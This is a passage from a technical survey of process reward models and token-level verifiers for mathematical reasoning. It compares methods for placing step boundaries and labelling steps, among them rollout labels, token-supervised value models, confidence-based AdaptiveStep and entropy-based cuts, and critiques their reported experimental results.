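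For soft labels, the problem is sampling error. With eight rollouts and a true success rate of 50%, the typical error is about 18 percentage points. A whole paragraph of bad reasoning may lower the success rate by more than that, but a single short line often won't, so the difference between the labels at neighbouring boundaries is mostly chance.

Binary search checks fewer boundaries, so it has fewer chances to go wrong. Each mistake does more harm, though, because the search permanently discards the half of the solution that contains the error.

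Self-correction causes this kind of mistake. Suppose one of the eight rollouts from line 8 of the 20! solution factorises 200,000 again, gets 2⁶·5⁵, and answers 40,000. The hard label at line 8 is then 1, and the search moves on to lines 9 to 16. It may end by marking one of the correct lines about the factors of 20! as the first error, while the false equality in line 3 enters the training data as a correct step. Better completers make this more likely. Ding and colleagues compared rollout labels with ProcessBench, a set of solutions in which people had marked the first error. Misplaced errors tended to come too early on questions where the completer was weak and too late on questions it usually solved.

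Xie and colleagues try to remove the repaired cases by having a language model read each successful rollout. If the rollout succeeded by revising the step being labeled, they count it as a failure. For one completer, this raised label accuracy from 61% to as much as 71%. The method doesn't correct the labels of sound steps from which the completer failed to reach the right answer.

If a solution corrects itself, its steps may go from right to wrong and back again, so a binary search has no single changeover to find. PRMs trained on the older pattern handle such solutions badly. When Yang and colleagues tested Math-Shepherd's PRM on solutions with right answers, it accepted 79% of those without mistakes but only 27% of those that contained a mistake that was later fixed.

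They replaced rollouts with a reasoning model that judged every step, including those after an error. On the same solutions, a PRM trained on those judgements picked a correct answer from 64 samples for 78.6% of MATH problems, compared with 76.0% for the PRM trained on rollout labels.

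## Verifiers that score every token

OmegaPRM could end a step in the middle of an equation. A verifier can go further and score every token as its own step, so nobody has to choose where steps end. Cobbe and colleagues trained a verifier like this in 2021, two years before PRM800K.

### One target for a whole solution

Cobbe and colleagues' verifier is a language model with two extra trained parameters. After each token, a language model computes a number for every item in its vocabulary, reflecting how likely that item is to come next. The verifier uses the two parameters to scale and shift the number for one reserved item, and the result is its prediction of whether the solution is correct. To train it, they sampled 100 solutions to each GSM8K training problem and checked the final answers. Every token of a solution got the target 1 if the final answer was right and 0 if it was wrong.

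Cobbe and colleagues compared this token-level verifier with a solution-level verifier, which makes one prediction after the last token. Predicting from an unfinished solution is harder and noisier, so the token-level verifier learned more slowly at first. It ended up more accurate and was still improving long after the solution-level verifier had started to overfit, fitting its training solutions better without improving on new problems. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that the extra predictions push the verifier to judge the reasoning throughout instead of memorising the final answer. This is plausible, because each training problem appears 100 times with the same right answer. A verifier that scores only finished solutions can do well in training by remembering that the answer to the problem about Beth's cookies is 6, but this memory is little use at a token that comes before the answer.

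A second experiment in the same paper suggests that predicting at every token helped on GSM8K mainly by reducing overfitting. The experiment used dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and also makes memorising harder. With 20% dropout, the solution-level verifier reached about the same accuracy as the token-level one, which gained only slightly from dropout.

OpenAI's 2023 ORM, which the verifier trained on PRM800K beat, had the same design. Lightman and colleagues gave every token of a solution the same target and, at test time, used only the last token's score. Not every verifier called an ORM has this design. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that some researchers keep Cobbe's per-token meaning, while others use the term for any verifier that predicts whether a completion is correct.

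### Fine scores from coarse labels

A verifier's scores and labels can differ in granularity. Cobbe's verifier scores every token but is trained with one label per solution. For the 20! solution, every token would have the target 0, including the sensible opening lines and the correct factorisation of 20!. Repeating that 0 several hundred times doesn't show where the error is.

The scores still vary within a solution. Cobbe and colleagues printed five hand-picked examples with each token coloured by its score. In one, the solution begins well, but its score gradually sinks. The solution then totals a bill at $64 instead of $88, and from there the verifier scores it as very likely wrong. In another, the model subtracts 400 from the price of the wrong jewel, and the verifier accepts the solution anyway.

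Identical targets can produce a falling score because the verifier averages over solutions. Suppose three training solutions open with the same tokens and one of them is right. The opening is the same text each time, so the verifier must give it a single score f, and its squared error there is

(f − 1)² + f² + f² = 3f² − 2f + 1,

which is smallest at f = 1/3, the success rate. Once the solutions diverge, their scores can diverge too. A token-level verifier therefore learns to estimate the chance of reaching the right answer from each point, which is what Math-Shepherd's soft labels estimate by running rollouts.

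These estimates are good enough to guide a search. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) trained a verifier on outcomes alone and used it to choose which partial solutions to continue. This raised the share of GSM8K solutions with right answers from under 35% to over 65%. In the Game of 24, where players combine four numbers to make 24, the share rose from about 10% to 80%.

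Token rewards can also be based on step labels. In its experiments on competition mathematics, *BoT-GRPO* (2026) gives every token a reward that comes partly from Claude Sonnet 4, which marks each step as definitely correct (+1), definitely incorrect (−1) or uncertain (0). The method then spreads each step's mark evenly over its tokens. This still requires dividing the solution into steps, and a wrong boundary would affect the token rewards.

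Better token labels remain an open problem. *One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation* (2026) still derives its token targets from final outcomes and leaves richer targets to future work. One suggestion is to use the markers of transitions between reasoning steps, which would reintroduce step boundaries.

### Targets from solutions that share an opening

Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Supervised Value Models for Enhancing Mathematical Problem-Solving Capabilities of Large Language Models*, compute the average in the previous example explicitly and use it as the target. They sample many solutions to a problem and label token k of each one with

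(right solutions that begin with the same k tokens) / (all solutions that begin with the same k tokens).

They call a verifier trained on these targets a token-supervised value model (TVM). In reinforcement learning, "value" means the expected reward from a given point onward.

One of their examples asks how many ears of corn Bob has left after four friends take some. Two sampled solutions share their first 93 tokens, through "Stacy took 21 ears of corn". One ends the sentence there and reaches the right answer, 357. The other adds Linda's 168 ears to Stacy's and answers 189. If no other sample shares this opening, the shared tokens get the label ½, and the tokens after them get 1 in the first solution and 0 in the second. A step label would mark the whole sentence about Stacy as wrong in the second solution, including the words that also appear in the right one.

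In effect, these targets divide a solution into steps, with a boundary wherever sampled solutions diverge, as in Sullivan and Koller's analysis of GRPO. But solutions can diverge without either one making an error at that point. Lee and colleagues also print two MATH solutions that are identical for 129 tokens and then rearrange the same terms. The right one opens a bracket. The wrong one doesn't, but it continues correctly for several terms before it loses a 6x. If no other sample starts the same way as the wrong one, its label drops to 0 at the harmless missing bracket instead of at the missing 6x.

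Once a solution has diverged from all the others, its remaining tokens are all labelled 0 or all labelled 1, depending on its outcome. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen after 15 to 20 tokens when few solutions are sampled, so they drew 100 solutions per problem for GSM8K and 25 for MATH.

Labeling takes little compute because counting shared openings needs no text beyond the sampled solutions. By contrast, running even one rollout from every token of a 200-token solution would generate about 20,000 tokens. Sampling solutions with Mistral 7B on eight A100 GPUs took 4.6 hours for GSM8K and 5.7 hours for MATH.

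They also contain no more information than Cobbe's labels. In the example of three solutions with one right, the TVM's squared error on the shared opening is

3(f − 1/3)² = 3f² − 2f + 1/3,

which differs from the earlier expression only by a constant. The same holds for every shared opening, so over the full set of samples both kinds of target push the scores in the same direction. They differ in noise. Training proceeds in small batches, and an ORM's target for the opening is sometimes 1 and sometimes 0, while the TVM's is always 1/3. One would therefore expect a TVM to behave like a somewhat better-trained ORM.

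Lee and colleagues found that a token-supervised value model (TVM) estimated token values slightly more accurately than an outcome-supervised reward model (ORM). They estimated the true value of each token from 256 solutions per test problem. For Mistral 7B, the typical error was 0.258 for the TVM and 0.281 for the ORM. For a version fine-tuned on mathematics, the errors were 0.241 and 0.247.

They then used the verifiers to choose answers to 500 MATH problems. Two models fine-tuned on mathematics wrote the solutions. Best-of-256 scores only finished solutions. Step-by-step beam search keeps 40 partial solutions. After each step, the verifier picks the best 10 and the model writes four continuations of each. REBASE is a variant that gives better-scoring partial solutions more continuations. The PRM came from Math-Shepherd.

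| Search | Mistral 7B: ORM / PRM / TVM, % right | Llama 3 8B: ORM / PRM / TVM, % right |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-256 | 36.4 / 37.3 / 37.4 | 43.8 / 44.4 / 43.4 |
| Beam search | 36.8 / 36.8 / 39.3 | 42.4 / 42.2 / 45.0 |
| REBASE | 37.2 / 37.6 / 38.7 | 42.2 / 41.8 / 43.6 |

The TVM has no clear advantage in ranking finished solutions, and its lead in beam search is about 2.5 points, or 13 problems. Beam search uses the verifier only once per step, so most of the token scores go unused. A token-level search could use more of them. AdaptiveStep, which divides reasoning into steps where the model is unsure, does this kind of search in its guided decoding.

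Lee and colleagues attribute the TVM's lead to the PRM's labels. They argue that a PRM learns to reject a whole step because its last few tokens are wrong, and so undervalues promising steps. On GSM8K, the TVM did have a false-negative rate 8 to 14 percentage points lower than the PRM's, with about the same false-positive rate. But beam search compares finished steps, and the sentence about Stacy is wrong by the time it is finished. The two verifiers also differed in more than granularity, because the PRM's labels came from rollouts. Training a verifier on the TVM's labels, but only at the ends of lines, would separate the effect of granularity from the effect of how the labels were made.

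### Spreading a step's score over its tokens

Another approach starts from a trained PRM and asks which tokens its score depended on. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, define a token's influence as the change in the PRM's score when a blank token replaces it:

Iᵢ = R(step with token i) − R(step with token i blanked out).

Computing this directly would take one run of the PRM per token. Instead, they estimate all the influences in a step from a single forward and backward pass. Inside the PRM, each token is a vector, and the backward pass gives the gradient, which is how fast the score changes as that vector moves. The estimate is

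Iᵢ ≈ gradient · (vector of token i − vector of the blank token).

This is a straight-line approximation to what may be a large change, so it can be inaccurate. For that reason Wu and colleagues keep the step's score Rₛ as a base and add only a share of it according to influence:

reward of token i = Rₛ + η·wᵢ·Rₛ, where wᵢ = |Iᵢ| / (sum of |I| over the step).

Suppose a wrong step scores −0.8 and has three tokens, with influences −0.6, +0.2 and −0.2. With the default η = 0.5, the tokens' rewards are −1.04, −0.88 and −0.88. The second token gets the same extra penalty as the third, even though the second raised the step's score and the third lowered it.

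Their method, P2T, adds these rewards to the ordinary GRPO signal. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B in three ways and averaged its accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks:

- with outcome rewards only, 48.0%
- with each token also receiving its step's score, 50.6%
- with the step's score weighted by influence, 53.8%.

This is a well-controlled test of granularity because the PRM and its step boundaries stay the same and only the distribution of the score within each step changes. Distributing the score unevenly produced a larger gain than the step scores had.

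The gain is surprisingly large for such a small change to the rewards. The weights in a step add up to 1, so in a 50-token step the average token's reward grows by only 1%. Changing η between 0.25 and 1 moved the result by at most 0.6 points. The choice of blank token mattered more. Replacing the padding token with the marker that ends a response lowered accuracy to 50.3%, slightly below the result for plain step scores. The ablation figures have no error bars, so it's hard to tell how much of this is chance.

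A variant that used the sign of each influence did worse, at 52.6%. In the example, it would have reduced the second token's penalty to −0.72. If the influences located the mistake, the signed version should have done better. Wu and colleagues think that the positive and negative terms may be unbalanced within a step. Alternatively, training may benefit from emphasising the tokens a PRM is sensitive to, whether or not they contain the mistake.

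P2T also depends on how the PRM divides the text into steps. Each token's reward has the same sign as its step's score, so when a step contains both a true equality and a false one, as line 3 of the 20! solution does, P2T penalises both. With weaker PRMs, the average fell to 52.4% and 50.0%.

Other methods avoid step scores by deriving a reward for each token from a model trained on outcomes or preferences, for instance by comparing the probabilities that this model and a reference model give the token.

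### Sentences first, then tokens

In *S2T-RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) question the assumption that finer rewards are better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model trained on people's preferences gives one score to a whole reply. They argue that people judge a reply by its claims and tone, while a token often has no interpretable meaning outside its sentence, so dividing a noisy score directly among tokens can amplify the noise. Their method divides the score among sentences first.

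To find out how much each sentence matters, they replace it with alternative versions. For each version they record how far the reply's score changes and how far the sentence's embedding, a vector representing its meaning, moves. A regression on these changes gives each sentence an influence vector vᵢ, the direction in meaning to which the score is most sensitive. A sentence's claim on the reward is then

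uᵢ = vᵢ · (β₁v₁ + β₂v₂ + … + βₖvₖ),

for a reply of k sentences. The weights β come from Nash bargaining, a rule from game theory for dividing a gain among several parties. In the idealised solution uᵢβᵢ = 1 for every sentence, so a sentence with a large claim gets a small weight, which is meant to stop a few sentences from crowding out the rest. The shares are

reward of sentence i = R · uᵢ / (sum of all u)

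reward of token t in sentence i = (reward of sentence i) · αₜ / (sum of α over the sentence),

where R is the score of the whole reply. A small network computes each α from the language model's internal representation of the token, and it learns alongside the language model. In training, these shares adjust the size of each token's update, with limits for stability.

Chen and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B on a dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless replies. They compared the full method with a sentence-only version, which spreads each sentence's share of the reward evenly over its tokens, and a token-only version, which gives the sentences equal shares and varies the reward only within them. Early in training, the sentence-only version earned more reward and stayed closer to the original model. The token-only version finished with the higher reward of the two, but was more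 prone to early instability when the learning rate was high.

Judges then compared the final replies in pairs. Each cell gives the percentages of comparisons that the full method won and lost. The rest were ties.

| Judge | Full method against sentence-only | Full method against token-only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 54.5 won, 35.4 lost | 48.6 won, 41.6 lost |
| A 7-billion-parameter reward model | 49.5 won, 44.6 lost | 52.2 won, 43.5 lost |

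The full method beat both simpler versions, but the judges disagreed about which of the two came closer. The experiments are better evidence that sentences are a stable unit for early training than that they are the best unit for the final result. They also concern dialogue, where the reward is a matter of taste, whereas in arithmetic a single digit can determine whether a line is true.

### Can a single token be wrong?

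Even in arithmetic it can be hard to say which token is at fault. The 20! solution contains the false equality 200,000 = 2⁵·10⁴. Read from left to right, it goes wrong at 10⁴, since 2⁵ does divide 200,000. But 10⁴ divides 200,000 too, so a reader could just as well blame the 2⁵.

*LLM2* (2024) trains a verifier on pairs of better and worse tokens. The better token comes from a reference text, but a different token may be equally correct. To find tokens that really are worse, *LLM2* has the model write several continuations after each candidate and judges the candidate by the quality of those continuations.

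The best reply to the objection is that a token's label can describe all the text up to that point, as a TVM's target and a rollout label do. Nobody then has to decide whether "10" on its own is true. This reply applies less well to P2T and S2T-RLHF, which assign shares of a score to the tokens themselves.

The reply matters in practice only if the value drops on or near the mistake, and by more than the sampling error. Detecting a drop from 55% to 45% between neighbouring tokens at two standard errors takes about 200 rollouts at each token, while a TVM's label late in a solution may rest on one or two samples. The experiments with TVMs and P2T measure final-answer accuracy, which can improve even if errors are located no more precisely. A direct test would need solutions in which people had marked where in the line the mistake occurs, and would compare token labels with line labels made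 from the same samples.

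## AdaptiveStep, which cuts where the model is unsure

Labelling every token by rollouts would take a lot of compute, most of it wasted, because the preceding text nearly determines most tokens in a solution. After "Stacy took 21 ears of", almost any model would write "corn", and the chance of reaching the right answer is about the same before and after that word. It makes more sense to run rollouts where the model could easily have written something else. Liu and colleagues presented a method for doing this, AdaptiveStep, at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. It places step boundaries using the probabilities that a language model already computes as it writes, so it needs no annotators and no rule about line breaks.

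### From probabilities to steps

For mathematics, Liu and colleagues built their training data like this:

1. MetaMath-Mistral, a version of Mistral 7B fine-tuned on mathematics problems, wrote 30 solutions to each training problem in GSM8K and MATH. After they removed duplicates, about 388,000 solutions remained.
2. For every token they recorded the model's confidence, the probability it had given to that token.
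3. They pooled the confidences from all the solutions and set a threshold so that 2% of tokens fell below it.
4. They ended a step at every token below the threshold.
5. From the end of each step the same model ran eight rollouts, which gave the step a hard label as in Math-Shepherd. The end of the solution got a label too.

They then trained two PRMs on these labels, ASPRM-L, built on Llama 3.1 8B, and ASPRM-M, built on Mistral 7B.

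The uncertain token is the last token of its step, so the rollouts start after the model has chosen it. The label therefore shows whether the right answer could still be reached after that choice. If the step ended just before the token, the label would cover only what came earlier.

Liu and colleagues base the 2% on an analogy with human thinking, citing Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) for the idea that deep thinking makes up 2% of all human thinking. They give no reason why that share should apply to a language model's tokens, and 1% or 5% would have been as easy to defend. The choice matters because the threshold alone determines how many steps there are and how many rollouts are needed.

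When 2% of tokens are cut points, an average solution of about 200 tokens gets about four cuts. Together, the solutions contain roughly three million newline tokens and 1.5 million low-confidence ones, so cutting at newlines would have produced about twice as many boundaries to label. AdaptiveStep's pieces average about 40 tokens, compared with about 23 for a line. The same confidence threshold applies to every solution, so a solution gets more cuts if the model was less confident while writing it.

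### Where the cuts fall

Liu and colleagues argue that line breaks seldom coincide with real decisions. Their counts for MetaMath-Mistral support this claim, but those for MetaMath-Llama support it less.

| Kind of token | MetaMath-Mistral: % of tokens / % of cuts | MetaMath-Llama: % of tokens / % of cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Newline | 3.85 / 2.70 | 2.47 / 6.69 |
| Punctuation | 26.92 / 4.61 | 28.40 / 14.91 |
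| Mathematical expression | 3.85 / 21.03 | 3.70 / 20.24 |
| Conjunction | 20.51 / 29.00 | 20.99 / 23.48 |
| Noun | 15.38 / 11.01 | 14.82 / 7.35 |

Both models were more than five times as likely to be unsure inside a mathematical expression as at an average token. At newlines, MetaMath-Mistral was surer than average, but MetaMath-Llama was 2.7 times as likely as average to be unsure. Even so, over 93% of each model's cuts were not at newlines.

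Conjunctions are the largest group of low-confidence tokens, and probably the least useful places to cut. In one printed example, the model has low confidence at "so" in a line about two people's ages, "so we can write the equation". It could have written "and" or "which means" and reached the same equation. Low confidence there reflects a choice of wording, and the rollouts after it are unlikely to add information beyond the previous label.

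A model can also be confident and wrong, which is the more serious problem. In the 20! solution, the false equality 200,000 = 2⁵·10⁴ ends at 10⁴. If GPT-4 had been unsure there, AdaptiveStep would have ended a step right after the mistake and put the true equality that follows into the next step, which no division into lines can do. But if GPT-4 had been confident, there would be no boundary nearby, and the mistake would share a step with the text around it.

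For code, Liu and colleagues used solutions to problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. Answers in the training set average 14.4 lines, while AdaptiveStep divided its samples into 5.69 steps on average. Comments, the notes programmers write between lines of code, received 80% of the cuts. Of these cuts, 91% were in comments that plan the lines to come and 9% in comments that explain earlier lines. Liu and colleagues treat the 80% as a strong concentration because comments hold "only 19%" of the tokens, but their appendix lists comments as 19.98% of lines and 73.85% of tokens. The share of cuts in comments is therefore only slightly higher than their share of tokens.

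### Choosing solutions and guiding the next token

In best-of-N, ASPRM-L was the best PRM tested in three of four comparisons. It came first on GSM8K with either model writing the solutions, and on 500 held-out MATH problems with MetaMath-Mistral writing them. It was compared with Math-Shepherd's PRM and ER-PRM, an open PRM that also scores at line breaks. ASPRM-M did poorly on MATH, which Liu and colleagues attribute partly to the competing PRMs' training data, which included MATH test problems other than those 500.

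AdaptiveStep also uses the PRM while a solution is being written, in a procedure called token-level value-guided decoding. The model normally decodes greedily, always writing its most probable token. When that token's probability falls below the threshold, the PRM scores each of the M most probable tokens as a continuation of the text so far, and the model writes the one with the highest score. For example, if the problem is 3 × (1 + 1) and the probability falls below the threshold when the model is about to write the value of 1 + 1, the PRM's scores determine which digit it writes.

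| Model and test | Greedy, % right | Math-Shepherd, % right | ER-PRM, % right | ASPRM-L, % right | ASPRM-M, % right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral, GSM8K | 77.10 | 75.66 | 75.13 | 79.53 | 77.33 |
| MetaMath-Mistral, MATH | 25.00 | 27.60 | 27.80 | 28.60 | 26.80 |
| MetaMath-Llama, GSM8K | 81.80 | 81.73 | 81.58 | 83.47 | 82.56 |
| MetaMath-Llama, MATH | 38.80 | 41.00 | 38.60 | 42.00 | 41.20 |

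In their introduction, Liu and colleagues report that MetaMath-Mistral guided by ASPRM-L improved on greedy decoding by 3.15% on GSM8K and 14.4% on MATH. These are relative gains. In percentage points, they are 2.43 and 3.6, or 32 more problems solved out of 1,319 and 18 more out of 500. On code, guided decoding solved 49 of 175 LeetCode test problems, compared with 46 without guidance.

AdaptiveStep should have an advantage here, because guided decoding requires scores at uncertain tokens in the middle of a line, where its PRM had training labels and the others had none. The comparison is still informative, since guiding a model token by token is a real use, but it favors a PRM trained on the same kinds of positions it is tested on. Liu and colleagues say the procedure adds no inference overhead, which can't be quite right, because a second model has to score several candidates at every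 uncertain token.

Guided decoding takes much less compute than best-of-N, but it also improves accuracy much less. On a harder variant of GSM8K, MetaMath-Mistral solved 22.8% of problems on its own. With ASPRM-L, it solved 24.56% using guided decoding and 51.56% when ASPRM-L chose among 64 solutions.

### Do the boundaries explain the results?

Liu and colleagues report that building their training data cost less than 70% of what it did for ER-PRM and Math-Shepherd. Part of the saving came from running eight rollouts at each step, where ER-PRM ran 16, and from using one model to write and complete solutions, where Math-Shepherd used several. The rest came from having fewer boundaries, and the same number of boundaries at random positions would have saved as much.

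The accuracy results don't isolate the effect of step boundaries either, because ASPRM-L, ASPRM-M, ER-PRM and Math-Shepherd's PRM also differ in their training problems, the models that wrote the solutions and the number of rollouts. The base model alone makes a large difference. ASPRM-L and ASPRM-M learned from the same solutions with the same cuts and labels, yet on GSM8K ASPRM-L chose a right answer from 64 samples for 90.45% of problems and ASPRM-M for 85.82%. Math-Shepherd's PRM, which is built on Mistral like ASPRM-M but uses line breaks as step boundaries, scored 86.50%.

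Another experiment in the paper tests the step boundaries more directly. Liu and colleagues used each trained PRM to score the same finished solutions, either at the positions it would normally use or at five random ones, and took the lowest score as the solution's overall score.

| PRM | Base model | Usual positions | Best-of-64 at usual positions, % right | Best-of-64 at random positions, % right |
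|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASPRM-L | Llama | Low-confidence tokens | 90.45 | 90.22 |
| ASPRM-M | Mistral | Low-confidence tokens | 85.82 | 86.96 |
| ER-PRM | Llama | Line breaks | 88.70 | 87.71 |
| Math-Shepherd | Mistral | Line breaks | 86.50 | 86.20 |

When scored at random positions instead of low-confidence tokens, ASPRM-L got three fewer problems right out of 1,319, and ASPRM-M got 15 more. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that training on many kinds of position teaches a PRM to score anywhere. That may be right, and ER-PRM did lose a little more when scored away from line breaks. But the result also means that once a PRM is trained, low-confidence tokens are no better than other positions for scoring, at least for ranking finished solutions. If uncertain tokens were the points at which a solution succeeds or fails, scoring there should have helped.

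The experiment leaves open whether low-confidence cuts help during training, because both ASPRMs trained on them. Settling that would take an ablation that changes only where the solutions are cut. One set of solutions would be divided in three ways, at low-confidence tokens, at line breaks and at random tokens, with the same number of boundaries in each version. The same completer would label all three with the same number of rollouts, and the same base model would be trained on each version several times to measure how much the results vary by chance. Best-of-N and guided decoding would show whether the cuts affect accuracy. First-error location would test the more interesting claim that a mistake is more likely to fall at a boundary when the boundaries are at low-confidence tokens.

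Mistral's best-of-64 score on MetaMath-Mistral's GSM8K solutions fell from 85.82% to 83.40% when its training data came from MetaMath-Llama instead of MetaMath-Mistral. Switching the model that wrote the training solutions moved the cuts, which depend on that model's uncertainty, but it also changed the text and the rollouts, so the drop can't be attributed to the cuts alone.

### Entropy, and forks instead of cuts

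AdaptiveStep's signal depends on which token the model happened to draw. Suppose a model gives 95% to "6" and 5% to "7", and sampling picks "7". The confidence is 0.05, although the model was nearly sure of something else. Entropy describes the whole set of possible next tokens:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …),

where each p is the probability of one possible token. In this case H is 0.20, which is low. If the model is torn equally between four tokens, H is 1.39, while the confidence is 0.25 whichever token it draws. Confidence therefore flags the unlucky "7" first and entropy flags the four-way choice. For finding mistakes, that is an argument for confidence, because a slip that comes from an unlikely draw shows up only there.

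Cao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Modeling with Entropy-Driven Uncertainty*, cut a solution at tokens where the entropy is above 1.0, roughly the entropy of an even choice among three tokens. Their method, EDU-PRM, also splits the solution into two branches at each of these tokens, one continuing with the most probable token and the other with the second most probable. Each branch continues greedily until the next uncertain token, where it splits again, producing a tree of solutions. EDU-PRM labels each piece using the outcomes of the branches that pass through it, so it needs no separate rollouts. This resembles the shared openings in Lee and colleagues' token-supervised value models, except that Cao and colleagues choose where the solutions diverge.

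Cao and colleagues found that the uncertain tokens were mostly function words and light connectives such as "then", "if", "thus" and "so", which they read as support for treating such tokens as natural boundaries. They also excluded a list of mathematical symbols, because splitting there produced garbled text. AdaptiveStep places a fifth of its cuts inside mathematical expressions and EDU-PRM forbids some cuts of that kind, though both methods are presented as finding the points of decision.

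The first version of Cao and colleagues' paper claimed a 98% reduction in query cost because EDU-PRM trained on 7,500 problems, while a comparable PRM from the developers of the Qwen models trained on 500,000. The number of problems is an odd measure of query cost, since Cao and colleagues sampled up to 120 solutions to each problem and ended up with 1.4 million training examples. PRM800K had also covered relatively few problems, only 12,000.

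A later version has a better comparison, for which Cao and colleagues trained their own versions of Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM at the same sizes as EDU-PRM. They also trained a variant of EDU-PRM that kept the entropy cuts but sampled the text between them at random instead of generating it greedily. The table gives two results for PRMs with 72 billion parameters. They used ProcessBench, the set of solutions with human-marked errors, only to test whether a PRM could tell right solutions from wrong ones.

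| Training data | Solutions judged correctly, MATH part of ProcessBench, % | Best-of-64 on MATH, % right |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd's method | 77.8 | 60.4 |
| OmegaPRM's method | 79.8 | 61.4 |
| Entropy cuts, sampled text | 76.4 | 60.3 |
| Entropy cuts, greedy text | 88.4 | 64.7 |

Entropy cuts do better than the older methods only when the text between cuts is decoded greedily rather than sampled. Cao and colleagues credit the greater consistency of greedy decoding. This is plausible because, if nothing is random between two forks, a difference in outcome between the branches must come from the choices at the forks, so the labels carry less noise. The result is evidence for decoding greedily between cuts, but it gives little support to using entropy to place them.

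The advantage also shrinks when the PRM is smaller. At 7 billion parameters, EDU-PRM judged 56.2% of the same ProcessBench solutions correctly, against 62.9% for the retrained Math-Shepherd. EDU-PRM still beat that PRM in best-of-64 on MATH, by 50.6% to 46.2%, but the version with sampled text came within half a percentage point of EDU-PRM. A 72-billion-parameter ORM from the Qwen developers scored 67.9%, higher than every PRM in the MATH best-of-64 comparison.

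The same trees can also be used at test time, with the PRM choosing the best finished branch. Lowering the entropy threshold from 2.4 to 0.8 raised accuracy on MATH from 49.4% to 58.1% and increased the average text per problem from 1,880 to 3,047 tokens. These experiments capped branches at eight, and the forks clustered near the start of the solutions, so a late mistake could sit in one long undivided piece.

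### Entropy spikes in reinforcement learning

Ding, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PRPO*, take the boundaries to the other use of a PRM, supplying rewards. Their starting point is GRPO, which gives every token of a solution the same signal. They find the k tokens with the highest entropy, at least m tokens apart, and let a ready-made PRM score each piece between them. With k = 5 and m = 10, a solution has at most six pieces however long it is. Every token in a piece then gets

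signal = (PRM score − 0.5) / 0.289 + (outcome reward − group average).

The 0.5 and 0.289 are the mean and standard deviation of a score spread evenly between 0 and 1. Suppose a solution is wrong and has an outcome reward of −1 in a group that averages 0. A piece with a PRM score of 0.9 gets 1.38 − 1 = 0.38, so training still encourages it a little, while a piece with a score of 0.5 gets 0 − 1 = −1.

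The boundary rule is slightly looser than its description. The program takes the five highest spikes, goes through them from left to right and drops any that is within ten tokens of one it has kept. Spikes at tokens 40, 43, 47, 120 and 300 produce cuts at 40, 120 and 300, even if the spike at 47 is higher than the one at 40. Each kept spike starts the next piece, whereas AdaptiveStep's uncertain token ends the previous one. If the spike is a connective such as "however", the piece before it ends where a clause or sentence ends.

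In reinforcement learning the model changes as it trains, a difficulty AdaptiveStep doesn't face. If the model grows more confident everywhere, its remaining entropy spikes might become meaningless. Ding and colleagues respond by citing *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which found that high-entropy tokens tend to gain entropy during reinforcement learning while the others stay about the same. This would make the spikes stand out more as training goes on. The argument is reasonable, but its evidence comes from training without a PRM's rewards, and rewarding each piece could change the model's uncertainty differently.

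PRPO performs well, but it is hard to see how much the boundaries contribute. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 61.2% of 500 MATH problems after GRPO and 64.4% after PRPO. A simpler method, which adds the PRM's average score to the outcome reward and gives all tokens the same signal, reached 64.0%. Giving each piece its own reward therefore led the model to solve two more problems than the simpler method did, and the 7-billion-parameter model to solve five more.

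Ding and colleagues also replaced the spikes with other boundaries. Accuracy was 2.4% with five random cuts and 29.8% with pieces of equal length. Both are below the 49.8% the model scored when prompted with four examples, so training had made the model worse. They suggest that badly placed pieces mix correct and incorrect reasoning, so any reward for a piece is wrong for part of it. But pieces between entropy spikes can be just as long and mixed. A likelier cause is that the PRM's score is unreliable when a piece ends in mid-sentence or mid-number, and that reinforcement learning then amplifies the errors. Scoring at random positions did little harm in AdaptiveStep's best-of-64 test, where one bad score can affect at most one choice.

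These runs were fragile in other ways. When Ding and colleagues normalised the PRM scores by the current group's mean and spread, accuracy dropped to nearly zero from the sixth epoch (an epoch is one pass through the training problems). So the 2.4% figure may reflect unstable training more than the harm done by random cuts. The most useful comparison, with cuts at line breaks, is missing. If cutting at entropy spikes works because they often fall at the start of a clause, cutting at line breaks might work as well.

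### Uncertainty against line breaks

Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) do make that comparison in *Segment-Aligned Policy Optimization for Multi-Modal Reasoning*, for models that reason about images as well as text. Their method, SAPO, uses no PRM. Instead, a second network, the critic, estimates the expected reward from each boundary onward, and all the tokens between two boundaries share one training signal. They tested cuts at line breaks, at steps the model was prompted to mark, at low-probability tokens and at high-entropy tokens, and favoured the cuts based on uncertainty. This is the most direct evidence for cutting where the model is unsure, but it applies only to sharing a training signal. SAPO doesn't label its boundaries, so the result doesn't show whether uncertain tokens are good places to label a solution or to look for its first error.

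Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) had already argued in *Segment Policy Optimization* that the pieces needn't be meaningful. They end a piece after a fixed number of low-probability tokens, reasoning that the chance of success is more likely to change there. Short pieces of fixed length can begin and end with the same chance of success, which wastes the rollouts used to measure the difference. The method can also apply a piece's training signal to its low-probability tokens alone. The full method beat GRPO and ordinary token-level training on GSM8K by 6 to 12 points, but those baselines have no pieces, so the margin includes the effect of everything else that changed.

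The five methods apply the same intuition in different ways:

| Method | Signal | Where a boundary goes | Cuts per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaptiveStep | Confidence | At tokens below a threshold shared by all solutions | More where the model is less sure |
| EDU-PRM | Entropy | At tokens above 1.0, except some symbols | More where the model is less sure |
| PRPO | Entropy | At the five highest spikes, ten tokens apart | At most five |
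| SAPO | Entropy | At the top few per cent of tokens in each solution | In proportion to length |
| Segment Policy Optimization | Confidence | After a set number of low-probability tokens | More where the model is less sure |

Gao and colleagues also tested the intuition itself, that the prospects of a solution change at uncertain tokens. They marked the tokens at which the critic's estimate jumps and computed

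lift = (share of high-entropy tokens with a jump) / (share of all tokens with a jump).

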